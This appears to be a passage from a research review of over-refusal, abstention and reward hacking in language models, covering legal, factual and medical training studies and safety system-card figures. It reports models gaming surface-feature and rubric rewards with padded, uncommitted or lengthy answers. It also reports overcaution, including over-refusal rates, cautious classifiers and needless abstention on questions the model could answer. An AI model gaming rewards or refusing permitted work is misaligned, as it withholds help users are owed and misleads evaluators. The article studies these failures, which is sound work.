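The matched pair is the better evidence, and it suggests that helpfulness improved without reducing safety. Automatic grading on about 9,000 prompts gave broadly similar results. The matched safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. On 620 prompts about biological risks, it was as safe as its counterpart and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

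The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point, was on malicious requests, and part of it may come from the scoring scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety education scores 2, so a model could gain a point by adding a standard paragraph of warnings. The human reviewers' preferences make it less likely that such warnings explain the whole improvement, but an evaluator that rewards explanations and alternatives can also reward routine ones.

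According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published with the model in May 2026, the model's refusals more often came with a useful alternative than its predecessor's did. But they were also longer and more elaborate, and sometimes strayed from what the user had asked. Anthropic responded by strengthening the instruction to be concise in its consumer app, claude.ai.

### Over-refusal in 2026

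The same system card measures over-refusal on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages. It also reports how often models responded to harmful requests without helping to cause the harm.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, without app instructions | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, without app instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.05% | Not tested | 97.23% |
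| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.31% | 0.34% | 97.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.36% | 0.49% | 97.98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.91% | 98.18% |

All of these rates are very low. The models that refused more harmless requests also handled more harmful ones safely, so there may still be a trade-off, but the differences are now fractions of a percentage point. The test counts a response as an over-refusal only if the model declines to engage, so an answer that leaves out the useful part could pass. Another Claude model graded the responses, and the result also depends on how dangerous the harmless requests were made to look.

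Some developers also add classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and can block a response. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on its standard safety tests for the model behind Claude Fable 5. But when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious, that they were stricter than ideal, and that they sometimes reacted to harmless requests. Measuring only how often the model itself refuses would miss these cases.

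Anthropic is cautious because models with advanced skills in cybersecurity and biology could substantially help someone planning serious harm. Because Fable 5.1 had become more capable, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity while it worked to make the classifiers more accurate. It expected the classifiers to block some harmless uses, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch. Attackers can also reword a request until it looks harmless, which is another reason for a margin.

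The reply is that refusing has a cost too. Bai and colleagues observed that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and completely useless. Yuan and colleagues point out that refusing everything related to dangerous biology would block a great deal of legitimate teaching and research. The earlier arithmetic left this out by giving every refusal a score of 0. If refusing a harmless request costs *c* points and answering a harmful one costs *H*, answering pays when the chance of harm is below

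(1 + c)/(1 + c + H).

With H = 10 and c = 1, the threshold rises from 9% to about 17%, and answering becomes the better choice in the original example. If the possible harm is a hundred times worse, with H = 1,000, the same penalty for refusing only raises the threshold from 0.1% to 0.2%. Penalizing unhelpfulness therefore matters for everyday sensitive questions but changes little for the most dangerous subjects, where users with legitimate questions depend mainly on safe partial answers and better ways of telling their requests from harmful ones.

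## Legal answers that never commit, and when "I don't know" pays

A model can also leave a question unanswered without refusing to answer it. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for sounding like a lawyer. The model gave a clear answer to about 90% of legal questions before training and about 11% afterwards.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

The questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning problems, and covered matters such as hearsay, jurisdiction and consumer contracts. The prompt told the model, Qwen3-8B, to end its response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". Training then used

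reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length,

with each feature measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped at 3. A right answer earned nothing extra, and a missing answer cost nothing. Nobody would train a product this way, but the reward is a fair stand-in for an evaluator who can't check the law and goes by how the text looks.

Before training, the model correctly answered one contract question with just "Answer: Yes". After training, it wrote 203 words about the contract's severability clause, which keeps the rest of a contract in force if one provision is unlawful, but never said yes or no. The table shows the results on 320 new questions.

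| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Right answers, when the model gave one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The fall of 0.791 in the share of properly formatted answers accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. The model may have kept its legal ability, but the evidence is weak. The 65.7% comes from only 35 answers, with an error range of 49% to 79%. On a separate set of 84 questions, the trained model answered five and got one right.

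Sahoo and Shenk also designed a diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, which rates from 0 to 1 how lawyerly a response looks. After training, scores on the 84 questions clustered near 0.99, although almost every response was wrong or had no answer. The score depends almost entirely on length, one of the features the reward favoured, so it rose along with the reward. It was a poor warning sign even before training, because the untrained model usually answered and still averaged 0.84 on the larger set. A check of citation format was no more useful. It passed all 12 case names that a program extracted from the trained model's responses to the 84 questions, including five mentions of "Boxx v. Long", which looks like a memorised pattern. Only a search of a case database could show which cases exist.

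### Did the model learn to abstain, or run out of room?

*Better Call Reward* proves that never answering is an optimal policy under any reward based only on surface features, provided that abstaining is not penalized. The proof assumes that the model can write equally long and citation-heavy text with or without an answer. Adding an answer then doesn't change the reward, so a policy that never answers scores at least as well as any policy with the same surface features. It scores strictly better than a policy that sometimes replies with only "Answer: Yes", because such a short reply gets a low reward.

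The first part of this argument shows only that an essay ending in "Answer: Yes" gets the same reward as the same essay without it. With unlimited space, the version with the answer would score slightly higher, since two extra words add about 0.009 points. The second part shows that long responses score higher than short ones, whether or not the long ones contain an answer. The proposition therefore shows that the reward gave the model no incentive to commit to an answer, but not that it gave the model an incentive to avoid one.

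The length limit may have supplied that reason. Responses were capped at 256 tokens, but the length reward kept rising up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to 250 in the second half, and ended at exactly 256. The prompt put the answer last, so any response cut off at the limit lost it. Stopping 20 words early to leave room for the answer would have lowered the reward by only about 0.09 points, but nothing in the reward would have made up for that loss.

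Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing or the length limit cut off its answers. Either way, users got no answer and the evaluator didn't penalize the omission. The cutoff looks more likely, because it explains both the missing answers and the nearly uniform length without assuming that the model learned anything about abstaining. Running the trained model with a higher limit would test this. If it then finished its essays with an answer, it had only learned to write at length.

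One proposed fix is to add a correctness reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, multiplied by some weight. With any positive weight, an essay scores higher if it adds an answer that is certain to be right. Getting the model to prefer a short answer takes a larger weight. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on surface features, and the average response late in training scored about 1.0, so the weight has to exceed roughly 2 even if the short answer is certain to be right. At the starting model's accuracy of 55.6%, an answer gains only 0.11 times the weight on average, so the weight would have to be about 19. Requiring the answer first and capping the length reward would be easier.

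### The chance of being right at which an answer pays

A reward for correctness also changes when a model should answer at all. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points, and abstaining earns *r*. A policy whose chance of being right is *p* expects

p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is more than *r* only if

p > (r + L)/(1 + L).

Setting *r* = 0 gives the earlier threshold for honest abstention, known as Chow's rule after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should abstain.

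| Cost of a wrong answer (*L*) | Reward for abstaining (*r*) | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0%, so always guess |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 3 | 0 | 75% |

With *L* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, a policy that is right 70% of the time has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for answering, so it scores higher by abstaining, which earns 0.5. The user then gets no answer, although the policy would probably have been right. The last row gives no reward for abstaining, but its larger penalty for errors produces the same threshold.

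Evaluators can unintentionally reward abstention too much. When someone asked *InstructGPT*, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. It listed factors such as the density of the cannonball, and only at the end mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) suggests that this happened partly because the researchers told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about uncertainty. The reward model may have learned to reward hedging in general. The researchers did not measure how often the model hedged like this.

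The scoring in the first row of the table produces the opposite failure, which is guessing. Under that scoring, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked for the birthday of co-author Adam Kalai and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for an answer with made-up details.

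A separate test for hallucinations doesn't remove this incentive if developers still compete on the other benchmarks. The paper therefore recommends that mainstream benchmarks penalize errors and state the confidence threshold in each question. A single model could then adjust its caution to each threshold and do best at all of them. *Nature* published a version of this argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

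### The right answers that abstention costs

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They compared this with a binary reward, which also gave −1 for abstaining, and with other values of *r*. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model was given retrieved documents to read.

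| Reward for abstaining | Answer pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The first row supports the argument about guessing, since the model almost stopped abstaining once a wrong answer scored no worse than "I don't know". Switching to the neutral reward removed 20 wrong answers per hundred questions and fewer than four right ones. Raising *r* further, from 0 to 0.5, removed 3.6 wrong answers but 6.1 right ones, so about 63% of the answers lost in that step would have been right. The formula predicts roughly this, because the higher reward should only change the model's choice on questions where its chance of being right is between 50% and 75%. The higher reward can still make sense if an error does far more harm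 than a missing answer.

The loss of right answers also varied between test sets. Averaged over four of them, again with retrieved documents, replacing the binary reward with the neutral one reduced wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8% and right answers from 52.2% to 44.4%.

Smaller models can react much more sharply. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The penalty for a wrong answer was always 1 point. Each cell shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know".

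| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer pays above | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite was right on about 47% of the questions before training. A model with that accuracy and no ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should abstain on everything once the threshold reaches 50%. Granite had some of that ability, because 15 of the 21 answers it still gave per hundred questions were right. Those answers would have averaged 0.43 points each, more than the highest reward for "I don't know" (0.3), but training at that reward eliminated them too. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

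On open-ended mathematics, a reward of −0.25 had no such effect. Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of problems before training and never said it afterwards. This fits the exposure explanation, since training can't reinforce a response the model hardly ever produces.

A developer can also give a larger reward for an abstention that helps the user. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward for questions that may lack the information needed to answer them. If a question is unanswerable, a bare "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, and a correct explanation of what is missing adds 0.7. On an answerable question, "I don't know" loses 1 point, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose a model would get half of the answerable questions right. A bare "I don't know" then scores better on average than answering only if the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 83%. With a correct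 explanation, that threshold falls to 60%. The weakness is that wrong answers aren't penalized, so the model should still guess whenever it is sure that a question is answerable.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the push towards abstaining on each question according to the share of attempts that were right. They criticise the neutral reward for fixing the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. But their adjustment also changes sign at 50%, so it strengthens the push on very easy and very hard questions without moving the threshold. In single training runs, it improved the balance between missed and needless abstentions on only 17 of 31 test sets.

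### How training silences a model that knows the answer

The threshold formula describes a policy that decides separately on each question, but training changes behaviour on many questions at once. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that this can make a model abstain even on questions it can answer correctly.

The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. They penalized errors enough that answering every question lost points on average. They then tracked 500 new questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

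When the researchers removed the hard questions' effect on the reward signal and left everything else the same, the model kept answering the easy ones. Training on the hard questions had made the model more likely to abstain in general, including on questions where answering would have earned more reward.

The KL penalty, which should hold a policy near its starting point, did not prevent this. If *a* is the probability of answering, both the reward's push on the choice to answer and the penalty's pull back are multiplied by

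a(1 − a).

This factor is 0.25 when *a* is 50%, but only about 0.008 when *a* is 0.8%. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither force can change its behaviour much. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero as the model gives fewer wrong answers, so the training curve looks like steady progress. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

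Che and colleagues think that TruthRL avoided this problem because, on its data, answering probably earned more reward on average than abstaining. The CRAG results are consistent with this. Before training, Llama gave more right answers (48.8%) than wrong ones (43.5%) when it had documents to read.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar pattern in seven settings. In one, a model could answer grade-school math problems with "I don't know". In the others, it could give a verdict, such as "this program is correct", that earned a fixed reward without proof. No run collapsed into the easy response if a real attempt earned more reward on average before training.

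Some runs that started slightly below this break-even point recovered because the model got better at the task. On one set of logic puzzles, where an attempt initially earned 95% as much reward on average as the easy response, all four models ended up giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles that called for it. In four comparison runs, real attempts were rewarded at random at the model's original success rate, and all four runs collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore recommend rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing the reward once the model has improved. Otherwise the model may learn to abstain on questions it could have learned to answer.

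Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The product can then hide answers below a chosen confidence. They reward the report with the Brier score,

1 − (Y − c)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Used alone, this score creates another minimal-effort strategy. A model that has a 30% chance of being right, and says so, expects 0.79 points. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and reports zero confidence, it gets the full point. Che and colleagues therefore add a separate reward of more than 1 point for being right. With this combination the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

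### Telling an honest caveat from a stock one

A model that hedges honestly should do so more often on questions it would get wrong. To test this, an evaluator can make the model answer every question, mark the answers, and then let it hedge or abstain, comparing how often it does so on the questions it got right and those it got wrong. If it hedges on 40% of both, its hedges don't help the user judge which answers are likely to be wrong.

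Published totals allow a rough version of this test. The table estimates how many right and wrong answers each model lost when it began to abstain more. The estimates assume that every lost answer became an abstention, although training can also change which answers a model gets right.

| Model and change | Right answers withdrawn | Wrong answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: Llama on CRAG, binary to neutral reward | 6% | 51% |
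| Jha and colleagues: Qwen, *r* from 0 to 0.3 | 14% | 62% |
| Jha and colleagues: Granite, *r* from −0.25 to 0 | 68% | 87% |
| Sahoo and Shenk: legal model, before and after training | 81–88% | 90–98% |
| Wei and colleagues: R-Tuning on grade-school mathematics | 97% | 61% |

In the first two rows, the model's failure to answer is a useful warning. We can infer very little from the legal model's failure to answer, as we would expect if the length limit cut off its answers regardless of their quality. R-Tuning, in the last row, fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to training questions that it never got right in 256 attempts. The resulting model used the phrase far too often, abstaining on 91% of the mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83% of them.

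Accuracy on the questions a model does answer is a poor substitute for this comparison. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) stop a model partway through its reasoning if its estimated chance of success falls below the reward for abstaining. When Phi-3, a small model, abstained on 90% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems, its accuracy on the rest was 64%, compared with 16% when it answered them all. But the user then gets only about six right answers per hundred problems instead of 16.

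The test also needs questions on which the model is confidently wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to abstain if the passages provided did not contain enough information. When the relevant passage was missing, they answered at most 3% of the questions. When Setiawan instead edited a passage to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. A test with only missing passages would have made their abstentions look very reliable. A check that compared each answer with the one the model gave from memory reduced the 41.6% to 13.3% but also discarded many right answers.

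Hedges in ordinary prose are harder to count than a fixed phrase, because someone must decide whether a qualified paragraph still answers the question. Even for abstentions, the judge model Pan and colleagues used had matched human labels only 82.3% of the time in an earlier check. Easy questions such as the one about the pumpkin avoid part of this difficulty, because if a model reliably gives the right answer when told to commit, a reply that the outcome is unpredictable can't reflect real doubt.

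## Medical answers that collect easy points and send the user to a doctor

Programs can't verify most medical advice as they can arithmetic, so developers increasingly train and test models with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. A model can earn most of the points without making the decision that matters to the patient. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on rubrics replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters, and the judge found that the reply met neither of the two criteria physicians had written for that message.

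### Why added points favour the cheapest criteria

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, which is negative if it describes something the response should avoid. The usual rubric reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried several ways of turning rubrics into rewards. The best scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, than training on a judge's single rating. But HealthBench uses rubrics too, so this result can't show whether the answers got better or worse in ways that rubrics miss.

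Under this reward, a model gains the same amount from becoming ten percentage points more likely to meet either of two equally weighted criteria, even if one is much harder. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct triage decision (how urgently someone needs care, and what kind) with a reminder to stay hydrated, which can earn the same number of points. A small model can't reliably do the clinical reasoning that triage requires, but it could already write the reminder before this training began.

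Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, one for the triage decision and nine for things that are easy to mention. An answer with all nine mentions and the wrong triage scores 0.9, while one with the right triage and five mentions scores 0.6. If the mentions count only when the triage is right (a form of correctness gating), the first answer scores 0 and the second still scores 0.6.

The condition also changes what a policy gains by improving. The table starts from a policy that gets triage right half the time and makes five mentions.

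| Improvement | Gain if points add up | Gain if triage must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Triage right 80% of the time | +0.03 | +0.18 |
| One more mention | +0.10 | +0.05 |

Weighting triage more heavily can achieve the same thing, but only if triage counts for more than four times as much as a mention. Tripling its weight gives the two answers 9/12 = 0.75 and 8/12 = 0.67, so the one with the wrong triage still scores higher.

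Real rubrics contain some points that are very easy to earn. One training prompt came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its rubric had 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Listing concrete warning signs earned 10 points. Repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident earned 8. Not committing to a single diagnosis earned 9, and an answer that named no cause would presumably earn those points too.

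### What each change to an answer earned

The researchers could see this incentive before training. They altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in several ways and recorded the average change in reward.

| Change to the answer | Change in reward (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
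| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Rewording alone moved the reward by about a point, so the last three changes made practically no difference. The unnecessary test didn't lower the reward because no criterion penalized it. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it so little partly because one criterion among about 30 is worth only around three points, and an answer loses none of them if the judge hadn't already given it credit for that criterion. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its main advice and names one more item gains about 6 points.

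In a similar test on training prompts, padding answers with correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for raised the reward even more, by 22.7 points. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward about a third as much.

### Higher scores, worse answers

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on this reward for 300 steps. A different judge gave the trained model two scores. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the response gets the main decision right for the user.

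Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell in a larger, 8-billion-parameter version of the model, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tracked it, well over half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Writing longer answers can still be a minimal-effort strategy, because much of the added text is advice the model could write for almost any patient. In one emergency, the trained model did not tell the user to call 911 until 2,165 characters into its answer. Judges that compared pairs of answers without seeing a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. One judge preferred them in 66% of the pairs on which it reached a clear and consistent verdict, and another in 94%.

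Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found the same reversal, with judges preferring the trained model when they had a rubric and the original model when they didn't. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria for whether something is present, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. They attributed this to rubrics that leave out important ways an answer can fail.

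A weak training judge can also give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often three stronger judges all rejected the credit on criteria for which the policy had just started to earn it. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was accepting a criterion with several parts when the answer covered only some of them.

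### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes protocol-level rubrics, or *ProRubric*. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria in each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as a short description that ends by stating what would make the answer fail, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent. The judge gives a single yes or no for each group, and the answer earns either the combined weight of that group's criteria or nothing.

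Improving on one criterion now raises the reward only if the policy also meets the other criteria in its group. Suppose there are four others. If the policy meets each of them half the time, independently of the others, it meets all four only one time in 16. If it meets each 90% of the time, it meets all four about two times in three. Scattered easy points therefore add almost nothing to the reward, while completing a nearly finished group adds a lot.

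In the test on altered answers, naming an item now earned 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and the unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2. The next table shows the results of training the smaller model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
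| Added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Added up, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up the points caused part of the loss. In medicine, showing the judge the whole checklist and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10 worked as well as ProRubric. The essential change seems to be that no criterion earns points by itself, and ProRubric's particular groups may matter less.

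Even with ProRubric, training left the model far less appropriate than before. The method still adds the groups' points together, so points from other groups can offset weak triage. In the car accident rubric, the group for recognising an emergency carries 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails it can keep 75% of the reward. The method also relies on the judge to notice when an answer leaves out one part of a long requirement, and failing to notice this was the mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found most often.

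The paper concludes that length is not the cause, because answers 42% shorter were no more appropriate. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the comparison doesn't rule length out. A strong KL penalty shortened the additive policy's answers to 4,100 characters and raised their appropriateness to 49.3, although it also stopped most of the learning. Length can't be the whole explanation, however, because a judge without a rubric preferred ProRubric's answers to the additive policy's in 83% of clear verdicts when both policies had the same limit of 2,048 tokens.

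Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, produced the highest appropriateness, 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Using a rubric to choose among finished answers did no visible harm here, and the damage appeared only when a policy could keep adapting to the rubric. However, the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, while ProRubric lost almost nothing.

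All of these scores come from judge models. On a standard check against physicians' labels, the main judge scored 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. A different judge ranked the models in much the same order but put plain grouping slightly ahead of ProRubric.

### How HealthBench grades referral, hedging and questions

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, points out that HealthBench's scoring lets strengths on some criteria make up for failures on others. HealthBench Consensus, a subset of 3,671 conversations, uses 34 criteria validated by several physicians, including six on emergency referrals, nine on hedging and four on asking for context.

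For referrals, physicians sorted the conversations into emergencies, non-emergencies and cases where the urgency depends on something the user hasn't said. In the uncertain cases, a response can either ask for the missing facts or explain which circumstances would call for emergency care. The baby with a fever is such a case, because doctors treat fever in the first weeks of life as urgent and the message doesn't give the baby's age. Under the other criterion for that message, a response should convey enough urgency without alarm, and the referral shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

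*Medmarks* (2026) explains that in conversations that test context-seeking, a model should notice when key information is missing and ask for whatever would be most informative. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) reproduces one of the hedging conversations, in which a user demanded a final cause for a headache and refused to give more information. The assistant under test replied that it couldn't diagnose the headache, mentioned causes from dehydration to infection, and recommended seeing a professional. This hedge was honest because naming one cause would have been a guess, but the same reply would have been evasive if the user had described a typical migraine in detail.

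The table shows scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). HealthBench Professional tests conversations with clinicians. OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, except those in the second column.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench, unadjusted | Characters per answer, HealthBench | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 95.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 55.6 | 1,764 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
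| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 56.9 | 1,760 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the three before the adjustment and the lowest after it. OpenAI explains that longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, whether or not the extra length helps the reader. On HealthBench it therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for shorter answers at the same rate. This rule would subtract about 58 points from the small model trained on added-up points, compared with 6 from the untrained model. OpenAI did not design the rule for answers that long, but the larger deduction would more than cancel the trained model's gain of about five points.

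OpenAI thinks HealthBench is close to the point where noise hides further progress, and recommends the Professional version for comparing the best models. Scores on Consensus also no longer distinguish these models. But models that do well on these criteria may still have trouble deciding when to ask a question.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on partial case histories. At each of 135 points, a model could ask for more information or recommend self-care, a routine appointment or urgent care. Asking was the right choice at 37 points, of which the best model recognised ten and the worst none. On a separate set of HealthBench conversations, no model sent more than 6 of 134 non-emergencies to emergency care. Excessive alarm was therefore rare, and the usual failure was to recommend some form of care without asking for the facts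 that the decision depended on.

The researchers then asked one of the models a separate yes-or-no question about whether it had enough information. It said it needed more at 36 of the 37 points where that was true, but also at 54 of the other 98. If it had asked a question each time, only 40% of its questions would have been necessary. A reward for asking questions could easily teach a model to ask one every time. The models chose from fixed options with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, so they might do better in a normal conversation.

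### The decline of medical disclaimers

Models tell users that they are not doctors much less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

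The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the decline also appears across OpenAI's models. GPT-4 gave disclaimers in 16.5% of its answers, GPT-4 Turbo in 14.7% and GPT-4.5 in none. The evidence on medical images is less clear. Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% to 1.05%, but one of the four 2025 models they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four models is about 10%.

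The study counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. It deliberately excluded referrals such as "I suggest you consult your physician", so these figures do not show that models stopped sending people to doctors.

The older disclaimers did not match the danger well either. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Its disclaimers seem to have depended mainly on the subject. With images, the models gave more disclaimers for high-risk findings than for low-risk ones. More accurate models also gave fewer disclaimers, as one would want if caution followed the risk of error. However, newer models may be more accurate and give fewer disclaimers for unrelated reasons, and the study did not test whether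 the disclaimers appeared on the wrong answers.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. They argue that fluent, authoritative answers can lead people to delay treatment or treat themselves wrongly, and that even a very accurate model can't replace professional advice. A disclaimer on every answer could remind users of this, but it won't help them judge which answers to doubt unless its wording really varies with the risk.

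### When "see a doctor" is the answer

A referral is the right answer when the user needs something a conversation can't provide, such as a physical examination, a blood test, a prescription or emergency treatment. Caution is most justified when waiting could cause severe harm, because the risk of death from a missed emergency outweighs the time and money spent on a needless appointment. The model usually has only the details the user chose to mention, and someone with a serious illness may leave out the one symptom that would reveal it.

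*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) builds this asymmetry into its scoring. A confirmed safety-critical error raises a separate flag that good performance elsewhere can't cancel. To get full marks on emergencies, a response must display the referral prominently and specify the right level of care. It earns nothing just for naming several places to seek care.

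Routine referral can make the important referrals harder to notice. Suppose 1,000 people describe similar symptoms and 50 of them need urgent care. If a model tells all of them to see a doctor, they can't tell from its advice which of them are in danger. Now suppose the model refers only the people it classifies as at risk, and that this includes 90% of the urgent cases and 10% of the others. It refers 140 people, 45 of whom need urgent care, so the chance that a referred person needs urgent care rises from 5% to 32%.

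Whether general or selective advice helps more people depends on how many follow it. If everyone followed every referral, the general advice would send all 50 urgent cases to a doctor and the selective advice only 45, but the general advice would also cause 950 unnecessary visits instead of 95. If only 30% follow advice that everyone gets, while 80% follow a specific warning, the general advice sends 15 urgent cases to a doctor and the selective advice sends 36. These numbers are invented, but they show that adding a referral to every answer doesn't necessarily make users safer.

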